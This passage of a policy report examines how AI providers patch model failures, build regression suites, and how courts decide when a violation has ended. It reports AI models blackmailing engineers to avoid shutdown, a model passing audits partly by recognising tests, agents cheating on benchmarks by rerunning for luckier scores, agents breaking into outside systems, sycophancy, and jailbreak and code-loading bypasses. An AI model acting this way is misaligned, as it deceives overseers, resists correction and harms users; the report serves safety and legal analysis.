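A fix can be too narrow even if nobody tries to get around it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude and other AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to stop this.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the AI always declined to act unethically. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

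A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked better. Training on these matched the best result on the original test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better in the separate audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better generalises further than showing it the right actions alone.

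Anthropic had already trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model was rated 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised that they were tests.

Narrow fixes were still a problem at the end of 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research into the inner workings of Anthropic's models, which makes this an unusually direct admission from a provider.

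But there is also evidence that broader fixes work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents had to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) at once. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

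A regulator assessing a fix should therefore ask whether engineers developed it using a varied set of tests, and whether it also worked on a test they hadn't used. Even good answers wouldn't show that the fix will last, because Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their improvements survived extensive later training.

### Updates that undo earlier fixes

Fixed behaviours come back because a model uses the same weights for everything. Training it to write better code, for example, also changes weights that its refusals depend on. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, by different amounts for different kinds of harm, according to research cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026).

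Evidence is mixed on whether the effects of early training last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, which made it behave worse in similar situations. This effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and good effects could presumably fade in the same way. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its replies. That later training also aimed to make the model harmless, so this was a fairly easy test.

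Newer models are often safer than their predecessors, but not always. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios, which measured whether an AI agent would break rules to reach a goal. The newer model's misconduct rate was lower in five pairs and higher in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large to be explained by chance in the sample.

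A minor update can undo much of an earlier improvement. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attacked three Claude models with the same automated methods. Resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of that gain was lost in the next small release, Fable 5.1. The models were also weak against different kinds of request, so a single overall score would hide some of the changes.

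*JailMeter* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. It tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. This may be because developers had time to train the newer models against published methods. If so, the trend is weaker evidence that newer models resist unpublished attacks.

The Gemma study supports this explanation to some extent. It developed attacks against each of four generations of Google's model and tried them on the other generations. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the harmful attacks transferred. Yet Gemma 3 was more vulnerable to attacks developed against it than the other generations, including older ones, were to theirs. The study ran the experiment only three times, so its ranking of the generations is tentative. But it shows how a new model could block almost every old attack and still be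 easier to break.

The result of a comparison can also depend on its design. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* examined how far the security of AI-written code lags behind its functionality. For models from three Chinese developers, this gap widened in the middle versions and later narrowed. The researchers saw the widening when they allowed 50 attempts per task but not when they allowed one. A comparison of only the oldest and newest versions would also have missed it.

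### Reverting to an older version

If an update caused the problem, the provider can restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

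OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the regression to an update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't detect the sycophancy, which none of the required tests measured. The standard evaluation results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway.

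The response was quick:

- On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- Late on 27 April, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the worst effects.
- On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The new instructions were an interim patch, and the rollback was the main remedy. Reverting has a big advantage over a new patch, because the provider already knows how the old version behaves with millions of users. The regression lasted about five days, and OpenAI could date its end fairly exactly.

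However, a rollback only restores the old rate of the behaviour. The previous GPT-4o was presumably sycophantic at times too, though OpenAI describes its replies as more balanced. Reverting doesn't help with a fault that has existed since launch, because no earlier version is free of it. Unless the provider changes its tests, the next update could bring the same problem back. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

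### Building a regression suite

A regression test is a stored test that engineers rerun after every change, and a collection of them is a regression suite. Software companies have used such suites for decades, and much of the method works for AI models. A sound suite could be built and used as follows:

1. Store every confirmed failure permanently, with the exact request, the settings and the version of the system. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.
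2. Write paraphrases, translations and other variants of each request, and keep some of them from the engineers who design the patch.
3. Run every prompt many times, since a single refusal says little about a rare failure.
4. Run the suite on the old, faulty version and check that it still detects the fault.
5. Add harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, and count how many the system refuses.
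6. Rerun everything after any change to the weights, instructions, filters, settings or tools, and add new attacks each time.

Storing past failures permanently matters because a patch for one can reopen another. In P2PATCH, each attack that succeeds becomes a requirement that the final patch must meet. Iranmanesh and colleagues compared this approach with a single attempt at repair, using attacks that the repair agents had never seen. P2PATCH blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the developers' official fix stopped, up from 78.1% with a single attempt, and 62.5% of those that got past the official fix, up from 42.1%.

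Variants should include different routes as well as different wordings. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) examines PraisonAI, a toolkit for building AI agents that attackers could make load and run untrusted code. Version 4.6.31 blocked the original attack, so the flaw looked fixed, but the software could still load the same code through a second route that the developers had overlooked. They didn't close that route until the next version. An image service might similarly block a request in its chatbot but accept it in its video tool. Garware demonstrates only one such case, so we can't tell from the paper how common they are.

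Anthropic researchers suggest testing a chatbot by searching for categories of ordinary request that often lead to bad replies. A fixed list of prompts will miss rare failures, and automated searches for the single worst prompt tend to find strange wordings that nobody would type. A category such as "requests to edit a holiday photograph" is more useful because it covers many things that real users might ask.

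Testing the old version guards against a broken test. Suppose a provider tests its image editor with an account that has lost access to image editing. Every request fails, so the report shows no forbidden images. If the old version, which is known to be faulty, also passes, something is wrong with the test. Garware adds a permitted request that should succeed. If that request fails, the result is "inconclusive" rather than "no violation observed". A provider could, for example, ask its image editor to brighten a landscape during each test run.

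The harmless requests need to be similar to the forbidden ones, as in PatchBench. Chen and colleagues instead measured general abilities and rejected any method that clearly reduced them. The models' ability to follow detailed instructions still fell in all ten of their main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because the tests were too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

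A new model needs to be tested with new attacks when it replaces an old one. If only 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks transfer, as in the Gemma study, 1,000 attacks that worked on the old model would produce 14 to 79 successes on the new one. The provider could report a fall of more than 90%, even if attackers could break the new model just as easily with new attacks. Retesting the old failures can't show how safe the new model is overall, but it is still worthwhile because a user who was harmed once has a strong interest in the same thing not happening again.

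Engineers can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and read the correction. Nobody can yet read an AI model's weights that way, so its provider depends much more on tests.

### Why training on the suite ruins the evidence

Training a model on a list of its past failures can be a good way to repair a specific fault, and Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow problems such as a particular jailbreak. But afterwards the list no longer measures how the model behaves on other requests, because the model may have learned little more than how to respond to that list.

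Suppose a test suite contains 2,000 prompts and the old version of a model fails on 20% of them. The provider trains the model on 1,000 and keeps the other 1,000 hidden from the engineers. The new version fails on none of the training prompts and 15% of the hidden ones. The hidden prompts give the only fair estimate, which is that the patch removed about a quarter of the failures. Counting all 2,000 prompts would put the reduction at more than 60%, and counting only the training prompts would put it at 100%.

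Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in the test can leave a provider worse informed than before, because the underlying problem remains but the test no longer detects it.

A hidden set also becomes less reliable if engineers keep using it to choose between patches. Suppose they try 50 patches that all have a true failure rate of 15%. If the measured rates vary independently by chance, the best patch will show a failure rate of about 12.5% on 1,000 hidden prompts, and the engineers will probably choose that patch and report that rate. Chen and colleagues caught their AI agents doing something similar. Of the 39 methods in which they confirmed cheating, 26 involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

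Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using separate tests for separate purposes. The agents improved their methods on one set of benchmarks, and the researchers chose between the leading methods with a hidden benchmark, then checked the chosen method with a further audit. Since nobody had used the audit to develop or choose the method, its result was better evidence than the benchmark results. A provider could do the same and have an outside auditor hold the final tests.

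When xAI asked Offlimits for the details of its tests, Offlimits could have handed over half of its successful prompts straight away and kept the rest hidden. If xAI's next patch had stopped the hidden prompts as well as the disclosed ones, the court would have had much better evidence that the patch worked.

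## What must a provider show before the violation counts as over?

Testing cannot prove that a patched model will never fail again, so a case can depend on which side has to resolve the remaining doubt. In the American water pollution cases it was the plaintiffs, while in Amsterdam it was mostly xAI. Some other rules require even more of companies.

### Stopping after a lawsuit has begun

Laidlaw Environmental Services ran a hazardous waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina. Between 1987 and 1995 it exceeded the mercury limit in its water permit 489 times, despite trying several technical fixes. Friends of the Earth and another environmental group sued in June 1992. Thirteen of the violations came after the suit, the last in January 1995. In 1997 the trial judge imposed a penalty of $405,800 but denied an injunction, because Laidlaw had been in "substantial compliance" with its permit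 since at least August 1992.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000; text on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit's holding that Laidlaw's compliance had made the case moot. Under the Court's voluntary cessation rule, a defendant that stops the disputed conduct after someone sues has the "formidable burden" of making it "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur.

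Even closing the plant might not be enough. Laidlaw told the Court that it had shut and dismantled the whole facility and put it up for sale. The environmental groups pointed out that Laidlaw still held its discharge permit, so the Court left the lower courts to decide whether the closure had removed the risk. A provider that switches off an image editor but keeps the model and the code is in a similar position.

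The date of the lawsuit therefore determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose a provider patches its model on 1 March. A group that sues on 2 March has to show that the danger persists, but if it sues on 28 February, the provider has to show that the danger has gone. The patch and the violation rate, p, are the same in both cases.

Amy Howe's *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* (2024) explains that the rule exists because defendants could otherwise stop, get the case dismissed and start again. The article concerns Yonas Fikre, an American who sued after the government barred him from flying. In 2016 the government took him off the No Fly List, and an official later declared that it would not put him back on the list based on "currently available information".

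In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the government's declaration was not enough to end Fikre's challenge to his placement on the No Fly List. The declaration covered what Fikre had already done, but the government might list him again if he did something similar. His years off the list were not enough either. The government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat its conduct, though it did not have to admit that it had been wrong.

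A provider's statement that its model now refuses every known jailbreak has the same weakness as the government's declaration in *Fikre*, because it doesn't cover new jailbreaks. The provider has to address two risks. It might remove the safeguards once the case is over, which is the kind of risk in *Fikre*, or the safeguards might fail despite its efforts to maintain them, as Laidlaw's did. A binding promise can reduce the first risk, but addressing the second requires evidence about p.

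This test decides only whether the court keeps the case, so a provider that fails it may still win. Laidlaw avoided an injunction by meeting the much easier standard of substantial compliance. A provider that passes the test may still face penalties for past violations. Justice John Paul Stevens, agreeing with the majority in *Laidlaw*, wrote that the claim for penalties would survive even if the violations clearly could not recur, much as the Fourth Circuit had held in Gwaltney's case.

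### Germany's presumption of repetition

German courts normally presume that someone who has broken the law once will break it again. Neither stopping nor making a promise without a penalty rebuts the presumption. The offender usually has to sign an undertaking not to repeat the act and to pay a penalty if it does. If the offender breaks the undertaking, the presumption returns, and rebutting it normally requires promising a higher penalty.

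In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement that Grok had posted about Campact, a German campaign group. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the injunction prohibits xAI from spreading the statement through the @grok account on X. The court held xAI responsible, even though an AI system had written the post, because xAI runs the account and had adopted the statement by presenting it there.

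xAI had the burden of proving that the statement was true, and it submitted nothing on that point. This is a separate burden from proving that Grok wouldn't repeat the statement. On repetition, the usual presumption would have been enough for Campact, which would not have needed to estimate how often Grok made the claim. German orders and undertakings also cover acts that are essentially the same, so a model can't escape one by expressing the same falsehood in different words.

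Under this system, a provider that signs an undertaking risks a penalty if its fix fails. That risk is small if the provider has blocked one false statement about one organisation. But a provider that expects 50 forbidden images a day would be foolish to sign an undertaking covering all of them, since a penalty of €5,000 per image would come to €250,000 a day.

The provider would have a partial defence, because German law normally requires fault before a company owes a contractual penalty or a court fine. It could argue that it isn't at fault for a rare, random output after careful testing. That argument is plausible if nobody could have predicted the failure, but it is harder to make if the provider knows its model will produce about 50 more forbidden images tomorrow.

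### Obeying an order imperfectly

In American federal courts, whoever accuses a company of civil contempt for disobeying a court order must normally prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The breach need not be deliberate. But in a 1993 antitrust case about video recorders, the Ninth Circuit recognised substantial compliance as a defence, under which "a few technical violations" don't amount to contempt if the company has made every reasonable effort to comply.

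The parties will disagree about whether 50 fake nudes a day are "a few". The provider will say that 999,999 requests in every million produce nothing forbidden, and the claimant will say that the model makes 1,500 such images a month. A fake nude of a real person also isn't a technical violation in any ordinary sense. A court would probably do better to look at the provider's efforts. If the provider left a faulty old version running, or declined to install a filter that its competitors use, it hasn't made every reasonable effort, however low its p is.

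An order to maintain "adequate safeguards" is easier to obey than an order never to produce a certain image, but it can be harder to enforce. In a 2019 bankruptcy case, the US Supreme Court held that civil contempt is inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited the conduct. The safeguards order leaves much more room for such doubt unless it specifies how to test the safeguards.

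### Supervising the fix in the Claude lyrics case

Courts can also supervise a fix without certifying that it works. In October 2023, music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over the use of song lyrics to train Claude and the appearance of lyrics in Claude's replies. Anthropic had introduced guardrails to prevent such replies, and the publishers wanted a court order keeping them in place. Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended an agreement about the guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024). She approved the agreement in January 2025.

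Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) contains these terms:

- Anthropic must keep the guardrails on its current models and apply consistent ones to new models and products.
- It may change the guardrails, provided the changes do not "materially diminish" how well they work.
- While the case lasts, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails aren't effectively preventing infringing lyrics. Anthropic must investigate and eventually answer in detail, saying either when and how it will address the problem or that it doesn't intend to.
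- The publishers can still ask the judge to step in quickly, and she can enforce the agreement.

The agreement handles updates well. Its duty extends to models that didn't exist when Anthropic signed, so Anthropic can't argue that a new Claude model has no history. NHTSA's recall queries have a similar advantage. Under the agreement, nobody had to decide whether the guardrails were good enough, and Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing.

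But the agreement doesn't set a failure rate or a test, or give the publishers a right to see logs. Suppose the guardrails let through 1 in 1,000 requests for lyrics when Anthropic signed and 1 in 500 a year later. That doubling would surely be material, but the publishers would need to send about 23,000 test requests to each version to have a good chance of detecting it. If they hadn't tested the first version while it was available, they would have nothing to compare the second with.

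Neither side appears to have reported any use of the notice procedure by early December 2026. That could mean the guardrails work, the publishers have stopped looking, or any notices have stayed private.

The agreement also left the larger dispute open. In March 2025 Lee refused to restrict Anthropic's use of lyrics for training, and her order didn't address Claude's outputs because the agreement already covered them (TorrentFreak, *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*). A year later, the publishers asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's replies. They say Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic answers that its training was fair use and that users cause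 any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026).

In a related case, Lee may decide how much an old output proves about a new model. BMG, another music company, is also suing Anthropic over lyrics, and Anthropic has asked Lee to dismiss the claim about outputs from models released after the publishers' October 2023 complaint. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic argues that all six of BMG's examples date from a 2023 investigation and that BMG accepts that later models have stronger guardrails. The hearing is set for 24 February 2027.

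If Anthropic wins, a plaintiff may need at least one bad output from each model it complains about. That seems easy enough to get from a chatbot anyone can test, but it would be much harder for victims of private image generation, who may never see the outputs. The requirement would also let a provider shift the burden back to the plaintiff with every release.

### Florida's request for independent guardrails

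Florida wants a court to step in earlier. Its lawsuit against OpenAI spent part of the summer in federal court, until a judge decided that the court lacked jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. The main requests are that OpenAI stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop misrepresenting how safe the chatbot is (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

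The state relies on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or entered outside systems, including the one at Hugging Face. It also cites OpenAI's own calls for regulation, arguing in its motion that the company's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

A court could check some parts of such an order much more easily than others. It could test whether OpenAI had added an age check, though some teenagers would get past it. But somebody would have to define "independent safety guardrails" and decide when they were good enough. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). On that view, an outsider would have to judge the safeguards before release, so the state would not have to prove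 a failure afterwards.

The request is also very broad for an early stage of a lawsuit. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) draws on the publishers' case against Anthropic to suggest that plaintiffs may get narrow commitments, such as guardrails, more easily than an order to stop training.

### The patched model under each test

In the running example, a patch cuts a deployed system's forbidden outputs from 500 a day to 50. No court has applied all of these tests to such a system, so the results in the table are inferences. They assume that the provider admits to the 50 outputs and, except in the last two rows, that each output is unlawful by itself.

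| Test | Who has to prove what | Result for the patched model |
|---|---|---|
| Water pollution suits (*Gwaltney*) | The plaintiff: another breach is likely | Still in violation |
| Voluntary cessation (*Laidlaw*, *Fikre*) | The provider: another breach can't reasonably be expected | The case continues |
| German risk of repetition | The provider: it has removed the presumed risk | The risk remains until the provider signs an undertaking |
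| Amsterdam summary proceedings | The claimant raises justified doubt, and the provider must dispel it | Not over |
| Contempt of an order never to produce such images | The claimant: a breach. The provider: substantial compliance | Probably in contempt if it could reasonably have done more |
| Contempt of an order to maintain adequate safeguards | The claimant: the safeguards fall short | Probably not in contempt if competent rivals do no better |
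| An agreement like the one over Claude's lyrics | The claimant: the guardrails have become weaker | Complies, because the patch made them stronger |

Under the first four tests, the patch does not change the result, and a much better patch might not either. If the provider reduced p to 1 in 10 billion, the service would still produce nearly two forbidden outputs a year. The provider's best option under these tests is to switch the feature off or, in Germany, to sign an undertaking and hope that the fault requirement protects it.

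The burden of proof hardly matters here, because the provider admits that its model still fails. It matters far more when nobody knows p. If the provider says only that it has found no failures since the patch, the plaintiff might lose for lack of evidence under *Gwaltney*, but the provider would lose if it relied on voluntary cessation. Texas is much easier on providers than the voluntary cessation doctrine is, since a provider there can avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation within 60 days and confirming this in writing.

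### Five ways to close a case

A court order or settlement could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in advance what will end the violation. The comparison below of five possible closing rules is this report's own synthesis, not a summary of existing law.

The loosest rule would close the case once the provider had fixed every known failure. The provider would have to give people an easy way to complain and keep records showing that it had retested and blocked every reported output. It could cheat by not looking for failures or by making complaints difficult. Even an honest provider could pass with a bad model. If people report only 1 in 1,000 forbidden outputs, a model that produces 50 a day will draw a complaint about every 20 days, and it has more than a one in five chance of going a month without one. The rule works best for public statements like Grok's post about Campact, because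 the people they harm are likely to see them.

It is harder to pass by luck if the provider must show that the failure rate is below a set limit on an agreed test. Before the test, the two sides would settle the set of requests, the highest acceptable failure rate, the sample size and the grading method. An outside auditor would keep the prompts secret and run them. With a limit of 3 failures in 10 million requests, the provider could pass with about 10 million requests and no failures, or with a larger sample containing a few failures. The patched model, which fails ten times in 10 million, would almost certainly not pass.

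Providers could game such a test by filling the set with harmless requests, training the model on leaked prompts or repeating the test until they got a good result. The rule suits harms, such as dangerous replies in conversations about mental health, that are fairly common and that nobody could eliminate without losing something valuable.

A period of clean monitoring uses real traffic, so nobody has to guess what users will ask. The court should set the period in requests rather than days. A service that handles 1,000 requests a day gets only 30,000 in thirty days, and if all are clean, the failure rate p is below about 1 in 10,000. A service that handles 50 million a day gets 1.5 billion, which would put p below about 1 in 500 million. To have a 95% chance of getting through those thirty days without a failure, the second service would need a p of about 1 in 29 billion, so the rule should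 allow very busy services a few failures.

A provider could pass the monitoring period by using a weak detector, restricting the feature to a few trusted customers or postponing a risky update until the period ended. An auditor could test the detector by planting known failures, and the period could restart after any major change. Monitoring is most useful for failures that leave a visible trace, such as a driverless car passing a school bus or an AI agent breaking into another company's system.

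Removing the capability would end the violation more completely, because a model that can't produce a forbidden output doesn't need a filter, but removal is also the hardest to prove. A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it, and brief retraining often reverses unlearning. The provider would have better evidence if it trained a new model from scratch without the offending material, and experts with access to the weights tried and failed to make that model misbehave. The provider could undermine these tests by giving the experts too little time or a different version from the one it deploys.

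This rule suits song lyrics better than fake nudes. A model can hardly reproduce a long lyric word for word if it wasn't trained on that lyric, but it may be able to generate a fake nude even if it was trained only on lawful pictures. The rule also suits models whose weights the developer publishes, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

The end of a violation is easiest to verify when the provider withdraws the feature. An inspector can check that the image editor is gone from the app, the website and the tools for business customers, and that the provider has shut down old versions. The provider might leave one of these routes open, or bring the feature back under a new name after the case closes. A court could therefore require advance notice and new tests before any relaunch. Withdrawal suits features that cause severe harm and that users could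 lose with relatively little disadvantage, such as editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

A court could use several of these rules in turn. It might first order the provider to withdraw the feature, then let the provider restore it once the model had passed an agreed test, and require monitoring of the next billion requests. The violation would end on the day of the withdrawal. If the model later failed more often than the agreed rate, a new violation would begin. This would give the provider a definite end date and a reason to do the tests properly.

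### Who should bear the doubt?

Providers can fairly object that an impossible standard of proof discourages repair, because even a good patch can't end the violation. A company might spend its money on lawyers instead of repairs, and may even avoid testing, since every failure it finds is evidence against it.

The best reply is that the provider chose to deploy the system, profits from it and controls the logs. In the running example, the provider could draw 10 million real requests from a single day's traffic and grade the system's responses. A victim who has seen one image can't run a comparable test, and a campaign group that tried to send 10 million requests would probably have its account blocked. If the burden of proof were on the victim, a provider could also benefit from keeping poor records. xAI, for example, has no reliable estimate of how many harmful images came from Grok's standalone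 app.

This reply is a good reason to make the provider produce the evidence, but not to demand evidence that can't exist. A provider can prove that p is below a stated limit, or that it has switched a feature off. It is probably fairest to put the burden of proof on the provider and let it choose which of the two to prove. To encourage testing, the court could also reduce the penalty for failures that the provider finds and reports itself.

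The reply is weaker for small companies. A service that receives 1,000 requests a day would need 27 years to collect 10 million real requests. It could use simulated requests instead, or the court could set a looser limit. A looser limit is defensible because the same p produces far fewer victims at a small service.

The case for making a provider prove that a violation has ended is weaker for developers that publish their models' weights, because they have no logs of what other people do with the copies. But they chose to publish the weights and could have tested them first, so a court can reasonably ask for the results of those tests.
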